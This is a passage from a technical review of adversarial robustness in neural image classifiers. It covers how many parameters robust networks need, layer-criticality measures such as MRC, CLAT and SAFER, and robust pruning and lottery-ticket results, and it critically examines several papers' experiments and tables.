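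Li and colleagues suggest that the limited size of practical networks may explain their poor robust accuracy on test data. The proof gives only weak support for this, because it relies on labels with no pattern to learn. The labels of neighbouring cat and dog pictures are presumably much more orderly. The third row is also more encouraging for real data, because work cited by Li and colleagues compressed MNIST's 784 pixels to about 10 dimensions.

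The number of parameters needed to fit the training data robustly also depends on the budget. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) expresses the budget as a ratio ρ, dividing it by half the smallest distance between two points with different labels. At ρ = 1 the regions around those points touch, and no continuous function can fit both. For N training points in d dimensions, when ρ is below 1/(5N√d), about √N parameters are enough, as in ordinary fitting. That threshold is about 0.00000007 for CIFAR-10, so it has little practical relevance. When ρ is above 1/(5√d), the paper's construction uses about Nd²ρ⁴ parameters, sixteen times as many for each doubling of ρ. This count includes weights of zero, which Li and colleagues leave out, so the totals are not directly comparable. The true minimum may grow more slowly, since the paper's lower bounds are well below this. ρ is a better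 guide to difficulty than the budget alone, because it also depends on how far apart the classes are.

Bubeck and Sellke called the link between their law and robust generalisation a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by considering a function that fits noisy training data below the noise level. Its error on new data cannot be below that level, so there is a gap between its training and test error. If the function is smooth enough, the gap remains under adversarial attack. But a set of functions can only produce such a gap if some of them are steep enough to follow the noise, which implies a minimum Lipschitz constant.

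For the full set of functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the minimum is of order n^(1/d), the same as Wu, Huang and Zhang found without considering attacks. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and with 30 dimensions it is 1.43, so the minimum barely changes with the amount of data. When More and colleagues consider only functions with low loss under attack, the minimum also depends on the perturbation radius and falls as the radius grows. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, so the paper links robust generalisation to smoothness without showing how large a network has to be. It also uses squared loss, which is unusual for classifiers, and has no experiments.

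### Why a large network can still have unused parts

Networks larger than the minimum size needed for robustness do not necessarily use all their parameters. On MNIST, going from 200,000 to 3 million parameters added only about five percentage points of robust accuracy. Much of the larger network may therefore have been redundant.

Training may also need parameters that the finished network does not. In *No Free Prune*, Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) extended the law to pruned networks, in which some weights are set to zero. They replaced p with an effective parameter count, which is the number of remaining weights plus the information that the choice of weights carries about the training data. For example, if pruning keeps 5 million of 100 million weights, recording which ones remain can take up to about 29 million bits. If the choice depends heavily on the data, the pruned network can therefore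 have a much higher effective count than a network of 5 million weights chosen before training. Kumar and colleagues argue that this is why small subnetworks that perform well exist but are hard to find without first training the large network.

Bubeck and Sellke proved that a pruned network can improve on the original law by at most a logarithmic factor. The same limit applies to distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. If most of a robust network's weights can be removed, the network was probably well above the minimum size, perhaps because the effective dimension of the data is low. Alternatively, the network may be robust near real pictures without being smooth everywhere, in which case the law does not apply to it.

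The need for capacity may be concentrated in a few layers. Kim and colleagues proved that, for some datasets, the first hidden layer of a fully connected network needs at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d) units. With CIFAR-10's dimensions and ρ = 0.5, this is 768 units. Their proof sets no such minimum for later layers, so widening the whole network to make the first layer wide enough would add many weights to layers that may not need them.

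## Which layers can change without loss of robustness, and can they be put to use?

Kim and colleagues' proof concerns the width a layer needs in principle. Zhu and colleagues studied trained networks, changing one layer at a time. For each layer, they estimated how much a small change to its weights could raise the adversarial loss, then retrained the layer with the smallest increase. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this raised standard accuracy by about two points with no loss of measured robustness.

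### Module robust criticality

Module robust criticality (MRC) is the largest rise in adversarial loss that a limited change to one layer's weights can cause:

$$\mathrm{MRC}_i = \max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\|_2 \,\le\, 0.1\,\|\theta_i\|_2} R(\theta+\Delta\theta_i) - R(\theta)$$

Here R is the adversarial loss, θ is the full set of weights and θᵢ is the set of weights in layer i. The size of a set of weights, ‖·‖₂, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The change to layer i can be at most a tenth of the size of its weights, and all other layers stay fixed. Chatterji and colleagues moved a layer back towards its starting values and added random noise, whereas MRC measures the effect of the most harmful change in any direction.

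The limit is relative because the absolute size of a layer's weights can be arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't affect any output. A relative limit lets the permitted change to the enlarged layer grow tenfold too, and Zhu and colleagues prove that MRC stays the same. A fixed limit would make that layer seem less critical, because the same change would be a smaller fraction of its weights.

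To illustrate the calculation, suppose a network receives one positive number x, and two hidden units each pass it on unchanged. The output is z = ax + bx, and a positive z means the first class. The only training example is x = 3, in the first class, and the attacker can change x by up to 1. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the two-class form of cross-entropy.

If a and b are both 1, the output is 2x. The attacker lowers x to 2, which gives z = 4 and a loss of 0.018. Together, the two weights have a size of √2, so the limit on the change is 0.141. The most harmful change within that limit lowers each weight by 0.1. The output under attack then falls to 3.6 and the loss rises to 0.027, so the layer's MRC is 0.009.

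Now let a = 51 and b = −49. The output is still 2x, but the weights have a size of about 70.7, so each can fall by 5. The output becomes −8x, and the attacker does best by raising x to 4. The loss is then about 32, and so is the MRC. These two networks give the same answer to every input, yet their MRCs differ by a factor of more than 3,000. MRC is therefore unaffected by rescaling but not by other rearrangements of the weights, such as large weights that cancel. (Casper and colleagues' pruning test had the same weakness.)

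### Computing it

The exact definition requires a new attack on every picture each time the weights change. Zhu and colleagues avoided this cost by attacking only once:

1. Run ten-step PGD against the trained network on every picture in the dataset, and store the altered pictures.
2. Freeze all layers except layer i.
3. Adjust the weights of layer i by gradient ascent, so that the loss on the stored pictures rises.
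4. If the total change exceeds a tenth of the layer's size, scale it back to the limit.
5. After ten rounds, subtract the original loss on the stored pictures from the new one.

This shortcut can understate the MRC because the stored pictures are the worst for the old weights and may not be the worst for the new ones. In the example with weights of 51 and −49, the stored attack is x = 2, where the damaged network outputs −16. The computed MRC is therefore about 16, half the true value. Ten rounds of gradient ascent may also fail to find the most harmful weights.

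Zhu and colleagues present a theorem that fine-tuning a layer within the permitted change cannot raise the adversarial loss by more than the layer's MRC. This follows directly from the definition, since MRC is the rise in loss caused by the most harmful permitted change. But the theorem applies to the exact MRC, and the computed value is normally an underestimate, so a low value does not guarantee that fine-tuning is safe. The theorem also covers only the loss on the data used to compute MRC, whereas the experiments report accuracy on test images.

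A high MRC is weaker evidence than a low one. It means that at least one change of the permitted size does great harm, but a layer with millions of weights might withstand nearly all the others. A low MRC means that no change within the limit does serious harm, provided the computed value is close to the exact one. It doesn't mean that the layer could be deleted, because deletion would be a change ten times larger than the limit.

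### Two layers of ResNet-18

The measured differences between layers were very large. The table gives two examples from the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In the layer names, the first number is the stage and the second is the block within it, counting from zero. The weight counts are based on the 128 channels in the second stage and the 512 channels in the fourth stage.

| Layer | Weights | MRC | Fall in robust accuracy |
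|---|---|---|---|
| layer2.1.conv2 | 147,456 | 0.09 | 2.86 points |
| layer4.1.conv1 | 2,359,296 | 12.94 | about 53 points |

Changing layer4.1.conv1 by a tenth removed almost all of the network's robust accuracy, which was originally 53.63%. Changing layer4.0.conv2, another layer in the fourth stage, reduced accuracy by the same amount, but the two layers had different MRCs. Once a network gets nearly every attacked image wrong, accuracy cannot fall much further, but the loss can keep rising as the network becomes more confident in its wrong answers. Differences in MRC between the most critical layers therefore need not reflect differences in how much robust accuracy is lost.

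The layer with the low MRC holds only about 1.3% of the network's 11.2 million parameters, while layer4.1.conv1 holds about 21%. Counting non-robust-critical layers could therefore be misleading about how many parameters are spare.

### Retraining the least critical layer

Zhu and colleagues use the low-MRC layer in a method called robust critical fine-tuning (RiFT), which starts from an adversarially trained network.

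1. Compute the MRC of every layer and pick the lowest.
2. Freeze the rest of the network and train that layer on unaltered pictures for ten epochs (passes through the training set), at a low learning rate.
3. Mix the old and new weights of the layer.

The mixing formula is

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{AT}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{FT}}$$

where θ_AT are the weights after adversarial training and θ_FT are the weights after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, then α = 0.7 gives 0.57. Zhu and colleagues tried values of α in steps of 0.05. Their rule was to take the one with the highest standard accuracy, as long as robust accuracy was no more than 0.1 points below its original value. The chosen α was usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

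RiFT's fine-tuning step does not apply the theorem's limit, which restricts changes in the weights to a tenth of their original size, because Zhu and colleagues thought that larger changes might also be harmless. RiFT uses mixing instead of this limit, so preserving robustness depends on testing each mixture under attack.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose from 81.46% to 83.44%, while robust accuracy barely changed, from 53.63% to 53.65%. Accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, rose from 73.56% to 75.69%. On other networks and datasets, standard accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.5 points. The stable robust accuracy follows from the rule, which can always find a mixture that keeps its robustness because an α of zero gives back the original network. The evidence for spare capacity is the two-point gain in standard accuracy without a loss of robustness.

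Zhu and colleagues also selected the fine-tuned weights by their accuracy on the test images, which inflates the gain somewhat, though probably not by the full two points.

The choice of attack is a more serious concern. The RiFT experiments measured robustness with ten-step PGD, run three times, and kept the lowest result. AutoAttack often finds weaknesses that PGD misses, and Croce and Hein traced some of PGD's failures to very confident predictions. Training on unaltered images can make a network more confident, so part of the preserved robustness could be an artefact of the attack. Testing the network with AutoAttack before and after RiFT would settle this.

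### Comparing it with other layers

If the low-MRC layer is special, retraining any other layer should do more harm. Zhu and colleagues tested this on the same ResNet-18. The figures are percentages.

| Layers retrained | Standard accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46 | 73.56 | 53.63 |
| The least critical | 83.44 | 75.69 | 53.65 |
| The two least critical | 83.41 | 75.61 | 52.47 |
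| The three least critical | 83.59 | 75.77 | 52.22 |
| The five least critical | 83.70 | 75.82 | 52.35 |
| A robust-critical layer | 83.36 | 75.42 | 52.48 |
| The last layer | 83.35 | 75.16 | 52.75 |
| All layers | 83.56 | 75.48 | 52.66 |

The comparison of retrained networks is probably unfair, although it seems to support the measure. Only the network with one retrained low-MRC layer keeps its robustness, but Zhu and colleagues apparently chose that network for its robustness and chose the others in some other way. Their selection rule requires a robust accuracy of at least 53.53%, and every other retrained network is below 53%. They cannot have applied the rule to those networks, since it would have moved the weights back towards the original ones until robustness recovered.

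The reason may be a looser rule. In the instructions for their code, Zhu and colleagues ask the user to choose among the mixtures that do "not drop robustness so much" and pick the one with the largest accuracy gain.

Among the networks that fell short of the rule, MRC made little difference. Retraining a robust-critical layer lowered robust accuracy by 1.15 points, and retraining the two least critical layers lowered it by 1.16. Standard accuracy varied by only 0.35 points across the choices of layers to retrain. So retraining a small part of the network was enough for the whole gain in standard accuracy, and it did not have to be the part with the lowest MRC.

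Zhu and colleagues measured each layer's MRC with all the others fixed, and they suggest this is why retraining two layers did more harm. Two layers might each be able to change safely on their own but not together. Zhang, Bengio and Singer found something similar in ordinarily trained networks, where resetting all the ambient layers together usually ruined accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the difference in selection could also account for the drop from 53.65% to 52.47%.

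It is fairer to compare the networks' standard accuracy at equal robustness along the whole path from α = 0 to α = 1. Zhu and colleagues plotted these paths. On CIFAR-10, only the path for the least critical layer kept robustness, which rose by about 0.3 points early on, and the path for the robust-critical layer had the worst trade-off. On CIFAR-100, however, retraining a robust-critical layer also improved both standard and robust accuracy, though less than retraining the least critical one. The plots are better evidence for MRC than the table, but they also suggest that a critical layer can have room for improvement.

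### Other explanations for the gain

The gain in standard accuracy also depended on the adversarial training method. When Zhu and colleagues applied RiFT to ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, MART or AWP, standard accuracy rose by only 0.33 to 0.39 points. With a fourth method, SCORE, it rose by 1.45 points. The small gain with AWP is surprising because AWP trains a network to withstand harmful changes to its weights. If that tolerance were enough for a large gain, AWP networks should have been among the easiest to improve.

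These variants may already use some of the capacity that standard adversarial training leaves idle. Or RiFT may mainly correct a flaw in standard adversarial training, such as attacking some images too strongly.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found evidence for such a flaw. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and identified pictures that the network classified correctly but that a perturbation of a tenth of the usual budget could push into another class. Reducing the training perturbations on these pictures hardly affected the network's final robustness, and a suitable reduction raised its standard accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other pictures made robustness fall sharply.

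Wang and colleagues improved standard accuracy at about the same robustness without searching for redundant layers. Such a gain can therefore come from better training of the whole network, and it does not by itself prove that a particular layer was redundant. RiFT's gain may still have a different cause.

### Later methods that update part of a network

A direct test of spare capacity would retrain low-criticality layers and compare them with randomly chosen layers at equal robustness, measured with AutoAttack. No later method did all of this, and most aimed instead to improve the parts of the network that matter most and freeze the others.

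Gen-AF, from *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024), stayed closest to RiFT. CURE, from *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (Gowda, Zonooz and Arani, 2024), selects individual weights. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced criticality-leveraged adversarial training, or CLAT. The same group's *SAFER* (2025) adapted the idea to vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

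| Method | Measure | Part that it updates | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiFT | Harm from changing a layer's weights | The lowest-scoring layer | Unaltered |
| Gen-AF | The same | The lowest-scoring 20% of layers | Unaltered, after adversarial training |
| CURE | Gradient of the loss for each weight | The highest-scoring weights | Unaltered and adversarial |
| CLAT | How much a layer amplifies the effect of an attack | The highest-scoring layers, about 5% | Unaltered and adversarial |
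| SAFER | Gradient of the adversarial loss for each layer | The highest-scoring layers, about 5% | Adversarial |

Gen-AF offers some evidence of spare capacity. Zhou and colleagues adapted publicly available encoders, networks that turn pictures into general-purpose features, to new tasks. They trained the whole network adversarially, then ranked its layers with the MRC formula and retrained the lowest fifth on unaltered pictures. This retraining raised standard accuracy and largely kept robustness. As they retrained a larger share of the layers, standard accuracy kept rising while robustness fluctuated and tended to fall.

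One would expect that pattern if only some layers were spare. However, retraining more layers on unaltered pictures might reduce robustness whichever layers came first, and the ablation study did not include randomly chosen layers. The attacks also differed from those in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Zhou and colleagues used universal perturbations, where the attacker computes one pattern from the public encoder and adds it to every picture. A network can resist these and still fail against perturbations computed separately for each picture.

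### Freezing weights from ordinary training

Gowda and colleagues asked how much of an ordinarily trained network must change for it to become robust. They trained a ResNet-18 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, reinitialized one or more of its four stages, and trained only those stages adversarially. Retraining only the first stage hurt both standard and robust accuracy, while retraining later stages did less harm. When they retrained only the second and third stages, robust accuracy stayed relatively stable over a long run, whereas training the full network led to robust overfitting.

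These experiments suggest that features from ordinary training can remain useful in a robust network. The retrained stages still depend on the frozen stages' output, so the results are not evidence that the frozen stages are redundant.

CURE makes the selection for individual weights. It gives each weight w the score

$$s(w) = a\left|\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{clean}}}{\partial w}\right| + (1-a)\left|\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{adv}}}{\partial w}\right|$$

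where a sets the balance between the loss on unaltered pictures and the loss on adversarial ones. In each layer, a fixed share of the weights with the lowest scores stays frozen.

A weight can have a low score without being redundant. If the loss contains the term 100(w − 3)² and w is already 3, the gradient is zero, but setting w to zero would raise the loss by 900. CURE can therefore freeze a weight because it is already at its best value. The overall results are also hard to attribute to freezing, because CURE keeps a running average of the weights during training and penalises differences between the averaged network's predictions and the current network's.

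CURE prevented robust overfitting, but its advantage depended on what it was compared with. The table gives Gowda and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. "Best" is the most robust point during ordinary adversarial training, and "last" is the end of that training.

| Network | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Adversarial, best | 82.50% | 48.21% |
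| PreAct ResNet-18 | Adversarial, last | 83.99% | 42.46% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | CURE | 86.54% | 50.23% |
| WRN-34-10 | Adversarial, best | 85.90% | 53.42% |
| WRN-34-10 | Adversarial, last | 86.63% | 48.22% |
| WRN-34-10 | CURE | 87.05% | 52.10% |

On the smaller network (a ResNet-18 with its operations in a slightly different order), CURE was better on both measures. On WRN-34-10, stopping adversarial training at the best point gave robust accuracy 1.3 points higher than CURE's, but standard accuracy about a point lower. Freezing weights can evidently help by limiting overfitting, and this benefit may be unrelated to spare capacity.

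### Tuning the most critical layers

CLAT is almost the reverse of RiFT. Gopal and colleagues looked for layers that make the effect of an attack grow as it passes through the network. Let Fᵢ(x) be the output of layer i and Nᵢ the number of values in it. They define the layer's criticality as

$$C_i = \frac{W_i}{W_{i-1}}, \qquad W_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)\|_2\right]$$

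If W is 0.02 after one layer and 0.06 after the next, the second layer has a criticality of 3. In practice, Gopal and colleagues use a single PGD attack on the final output to estimate W for all layers. After 50 or more epochs of adversarial training, they freeze all but the most critical layers. They train those layers to classify unaltered pictures correctly and to change their output less under attack. They choose the layers again every ten epochs.

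Unlike MRC, this measure is affected by rescaling. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 makes the first look ten times more critical and the second ten times less, without changing the network's answers. The measure also depends on the number of outputs a layer has. If an attack changes each of N outputs by the same amount c, then W is c/√N, so a layer that halves the number of values looks about 40% more critical for that reason alone.

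CLAT and MRC also seem to pick out different layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, CLAT tuned one layer with 590,000 weights, which matches the size of a layer in the third stage. By the same numbering, the five layers CLAT ranks as most critical all come before the fourth stage. The two layers for which Zhu and colleagues reported losing nearly all robust accuracy are both in the fourth stage. The two papers therefore use "critical" differently, and a layer that CLAT freezes may not be safe for RiFT to retrain.

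Gopal and colleagues included the controls that most of this work lacks. The table combines their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as percentages.

| Layers tuned | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ten-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most critical | 83.89 | 55.37 | 42.86 |
| Least critical | 82.56 | 54.01 | 40.91 |
| Random | 78.02 | 51.03 | 33.50 |
| None (adversarial training only) | 81.46 | 53.63 | 40.48 |

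Tuning the most critical layers worked best, as it did in ResNet-50 and another convolutional network, DenseNet-121. But in all three networks, tuning the least critical layers also gave better results than ordinary adversarial training, while tuning random layers gave much worse ones. If criticality determined how much it helped to tune a layer, random layers should usually have given results between those of the most and least critical layers. Gopal and colleagues chose the best number of layers for both the most and least critical selections. If they did not do the same for random layers, that might explain part of the gap.

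The choice of layers also had to change during training. When Gopal and colleagues tuned the same critical layers throughout, ResNet-50's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD was 54.22%, below the 56.35% from ordinary adversarial training. When they reselected the layers every ten epochs, it was 59.54%. All the frozen layers had already gone through many epochs of adversarial training, so CLAT's success means that most layers don't need further training at a given moment, but it is little evidence of whether the network needs those layers at all.

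Gopal and colleagues' comparison of CLAT with RiFT is less reliable. The RiFT figures for ResNet-18 match Zhu and colleagues' to two decimal places, although one paper used ten-step PGD and the other reports using twenty steps. For WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-100, the comparison lists RiFT's standard accuracy as 62.35%, which was its accuracy before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it was 64.56%, higher than CLAT's 62.38%.

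### Transformers and language models

SAFER's measure is closer to MRC, since both are based on the rise in adversarial loss when one layer's weights change. But Gopal and colleagues set the same fixed limit on the weight change for every layer and estimate the rise from the gradient. They then use adversarial images to tune the layers with the highest values, with a method that favours weights where the loss stays low under small changes. They take a high value as a sign that the layer is prone to overfitting. Zhu and colleagues take it as a sign that the layer is important for robustness, and both could be true of the same layer.

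The benefit of choosing these layers depends on the attack. The table gives the robust accuracy (%) of three vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with ordinary adversarial training as the baseline.

| Network | PGD: baseline | PGD: random layers | PGD: SAFER | AutoAttack: baseline | AutoAttack: random layers | AutoAttack: SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 48.10 | 65.46 | 68.50 | 43.62 | 45.38 | 50.12 |
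| ViT-S | 50.86 | 64.35 | 68.89 | 46.37 | 46.19 | 50.12 |
| Swin-B | 50.19 | 49.72 | 53.65 | 46.89 | 44.38 | 52.00 |

Under PGD, updating random layers gave most of SAFER's improvement in the first two networks, but under AutoAttack it gave little or none. For DeiT-Ti, SAFER's robust accuracy was 18 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, so PGD greatly overstated its robustness. Judged by AutoAttack, the choice of layers mattered, and SAFER improved robust accuracy by about four to seven points. Like the CLAT results, these results support updating only selected layers but don't show whether the frozen layers are spare.

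Gopal and colleagues also applied RiFT to two of these transformers. Robust accuracy under PGD fell from 48.10% to 44.32% in DeiT-Ti and from 50.86% to 45.93% in ViT-S. They concluded that measures designed for convolutional networks do not suit transformers, whose layers are of several types. But RiFT's original rule would have rejected any mixture that lost four or five points, so they cannot have applied it in the same form, and the result is only weak evidence that transformers lack layers that can safely change.

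In language models, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) updated a much smaller part of the network, between 0.0066% and 0.0203% of the parameters. Each training step was 13% to 32% faster than with LAT, a method that updates the full model, and peak memory use was 57% to 74% lower. The small update provided some robustness, and more relative to the training resources used than full updates did, but full updates produced more robust models overall.

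## How much of a robust network can be removed?

Pruning deletes weights, so it is a harsher test than changing a layer slightly. In a ResNet-18 trained for robustness on CIFAR-10, several methods can delete 90% of the weights and lose only about one to four percentage points of robust accuracy. But all of these methods retrain the remaining weights, which may have taken over the function of the deleted ones. A network may also need extra weights to train well, even if it can do without them afterwards. Comparing a pruned network with one that was the smaller size from the start could test this.

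### Choosing which weights to delete

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, assumes that the weights closest to zero matter least:

1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Set the smallest weights to zero, for example the smallest 90%.
3. Train the remaining weights adversarially for more epochs, keeping the deleted ones at zero.

The size of a weight is only a rough guide to its effect on robustness. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, replaced the second step with a search for the deletions that do the least harm under attack. The search looks for a mask m, a list with a 0 or 1 for each of the N weights, that solves

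$$\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^N,\;\|m\|_0\le k}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta\odot m, x, y)\right]$$

Here θ are the trained weights (fixed during the search), k is the number of weights to keep, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by its 0 or 1.

HYDRA gives each weight an adjustable score to decide whether to keep or remove it, because gradient descent can't adjust a value that can only be 0 or 1. Each score starts in proportion to its weight. At each step, the network classifies adversarial images using only the k weights whose scores are largest in absolute value. Gradient descent then adjusts every score, including those of the weights left out. After 20 epochs, HYDRA removes the lowest-scoring weights and retrains the rest.

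Suppose a layer has weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1, and pruning keeps two of them. HYDRA gives the first two the largest starting scores, so its initial choice is the same as in magnitude pruning. If the adversarial loss would be lower with −0.1 in place of 0.3, the score of −0.1 can grow until it replaces 0.3. The starting scores were essential, since with random ones HYDRA did no better at 90% pruning than training a sparse network from scratch.

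### What HYDRA could remove

Sehwag and colleagues tested HYDRA on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The table shows robust accuracy (%) under 50-step PGD for each share of weights deleted. VGG-16 is a convolutional network without shortcut connections.

| Dataset | Network | None | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 51.9 | 49.5 | 48.7 | 41.7 |
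| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-4 | 57.2 | 55.2 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| SVHN | VGG-16 | 53.5 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 46.8 |
| SVHN | WRN-28-4 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 32.0 | – | 21.4 | 13.0 |

Deleting 95% of the weights reduced robust accuracy by at most about three points on the two smaller datasets, but by a third of its original value on ImageNet.

The method of choosing which weights to remove mattered most when nearly all of them were removed. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy after magnitude pruning was 47.7% with 90% of the weights removed, 1.8 points below HYDRA. With 99% removed, it was 34.1%, 7.6 points below HYDRA.

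Pruning also reduced robust accuracy less in a wider network. Deleting 90% of the weights lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.3 points for WRN-28-10, compared with 2.0 points for WRN-28-4. However, WRN-28-10 still had about 3.6 million weights after pruning, while WRN-28-4 had about 0.6 million.

These figures are for removing individual weights. Removing whole filters did far more damage. When HYDRA removed half the filters of VGG-16, which eliminates about three-quarters of the weights, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 38.0%.

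### Sparsity under ordinary and adversarial training

Sehwag and colleagues also trained networks that were sparse from the start, to see whether a shortage of weights hurts adversarial training more than ordinary training. They used VGG4, a small network with 460,000 parameters. With 75% of the weights missing, robust accuracy was 0.74 of the dense network's at ε = 8/255 and 0.79 at ε = 2/255. In separate networks trained without attacks, the same sparsity left standard accuracy at 0.92 of the dense level.

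The fractions exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because robust accuracy starts lower. If the dense networks had scored 90% without attacks and 40% under attack, the losses would be about 7 and 10 points. A sparse VGG4 also has only about 115,000 weights, but pruning gave a similar result in the much larger VGG-16. Deleting 99% of the weights with HYDRA lowered an ordinarily trained network's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.7 points and an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by 10.2 points.

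### Small from the start, or pruned to the same size?

*Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compares small networks with large ones pruned to the same width. The pruning deleted whole filters, so the pruned networks had the same architecture as the small ones.

Their method prunes gradually during adversarial training. Alongside the weights θ it keeps a pruned copy z and a running correction u, and repeats three steps:

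1. Train θ to lower the adversarial loss plus a penalty, (ρ/2)‖θ − z + u‖², which pulls the weights towards the pruned copy.
2. Make a new z by keeping the largest filters of θ + u and setting the others to zero.
3. Add the remaining difference, θ − z, to u.

The correction strengthens the pull on any weight that stays away from its target. By the end, the filters due for deletion have shrunk, and the rest of the network has had time to adapt.

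The table gives robust accuracy (%) under PGD. Width 1 on MNIST is Mądry and colleagues' smallest network, and width 1 on CIFAR-10 is a ResNet-18 with a sixteenth of the usual channels. The pruned figures are the best from several starting widths, which favours pruning slightly.

| Final width | MNIST, trained at that width | MNIST, pruned | CIFAR-10, trained at that width | CIFAR-10, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
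| 1 | 11.35 | 92.16 | 34.40 | 38.01 |
| 2 | 11.35 | 93.93 | 42.45 | 43.17 |
| 4 | 91.38 | 94.77 | 44.99 | 47.19 |
| 8 | 93.51 | 95.44 | 47.28 | 48.00 |

On MNIST, the two smallest networks gave every image the same label when trained from scratch, as Mądry and colleagues had found. Pruned networks of the same size were highly robust, so the failure came from training, not a lack of capacity. The smallest has only about 13,500 parameters, so Bubeck and Sellke's estimate of 200,000 for MNIST reflects the size at which training began to work, not the smallest network that can be robust.

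Small networks occasionally succeeded without pruning. Ye and colleagues trained the smallest network ten times with each combination of seven ways of drawing the starting weights and three optimisers. Nearly all combinations failed in every run. In one exception, a single run of the ten worked, and the average robust accuracy was 19.02%. If the nine failures each scored 11.35%, the successful run reached about 88%, not far below the pruned network. With another way of drawing the weights, the average was 70.47%, so most runs must have worked.

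Ye and colleagues suggest that large networks converge more easily, while small ones often get stuck at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall. If so, extra parameters help training find a robust solution that a smaller network could also represent.

The CIFAR-10 results support this explanation much less strongly. At widths of 2 and above, pruning improved robust accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points. Extra weights seem to make a large difference where small networks fail to train at all, and a modest one elsewhere.

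### Robust lottery tickets

If large networks train better because they contain good starting points, researchers might be able to find those starting points and train only them. Frankle and Carbin proposed this idea for ordinary training as the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that can match the full network when trained alone from its original starting weights. To find a ticket, researchers save the starting weights, train the network, delete the smallest weights, and reset the rest to their saved values.

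Ye and colleagues got mixed results when they tested this idea on MNIST by passing starting weights from larger networks to smaller ones. Most of the smallest networks still failed, but one of width 2 reached 90.19% robust accuracy with starting weights from a network of width 8. At width 4, starting weights from width 8 gave 94.66%, compared with 91.38% from ordinary starting weights.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*, attributed the failures to the size of the networks. They reproduced the collapse at 80% pruning in a small network trained on MNIST, but found working tickets on the same dataset with the larger VGG-16.

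On CIFAR-10, a WRN-34-10 with 80% of its weights removed before adversarial training, leaving about 9 million, reached 50.37% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD after 40 epochs. The full network reached 50.07%. Finding and training the smaller network took 51% of the time needed to train the full one.

The search used a network trained with FGSM. In the VGG-16 experiment, that network had 89% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.4% under 20-step PGD. The subnetwork it produced could still be trained to be robust, so finding a good subnetwork requires training a full-size network first, but not a robust one.

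Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) found in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* that pruned networks that kept their trained weights became more robust than networks with the same structure and new random weights. This again fits the idea that large networks help training, although the pruned networks also had more training in total.

### Networks that are sparse throughout training

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, found that a network may not need its full set of weights at any stage. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a fifth or a tenth of the usual weights, arranged in four ways:

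- **Small dense network:** fewer channels, with all their connections.
- **Random connections:** the usual channels, with randomly deleted weights.
- **Random connections with layer quotas:** the same, but with a formula setting how many weights each layer keeps.
- **Flying Bird:** a method that regularly deletes the smallest weights during adversarial training and restores others where the gradient is largest, keeping the total fixed.

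The table gives robust accuracy (%) under 20-step PGD at the best point of training and at the end.

| Network | 20% of weights, best | 20%, end | 10% of weights, best | 10%, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense | 49.04 | 44.18 | 46.81 | 45.48 |
| Random connections | 49.32 | 43.97 | 47.09 | 44.97 |
| Random with layer quotas | 51.12 | 46.74 | 49.74 | 48.05 |
| Flying Bird | 51.62 | 46.37 | 50.97 | 48.10 |

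The full network reached 51.10% at its best and 43.61% at the end. A network with a random fifth of the connections, given suitable quotas, therefore matched the full network's best result. No earlier training had chosen those connections, and the other weights were absent from the first step. This is evidence that adversarial training does not need all the extra weights, even temporarily. The small dense network had the same number of weights as the sparse one, so it lacked a good arrangement of them.

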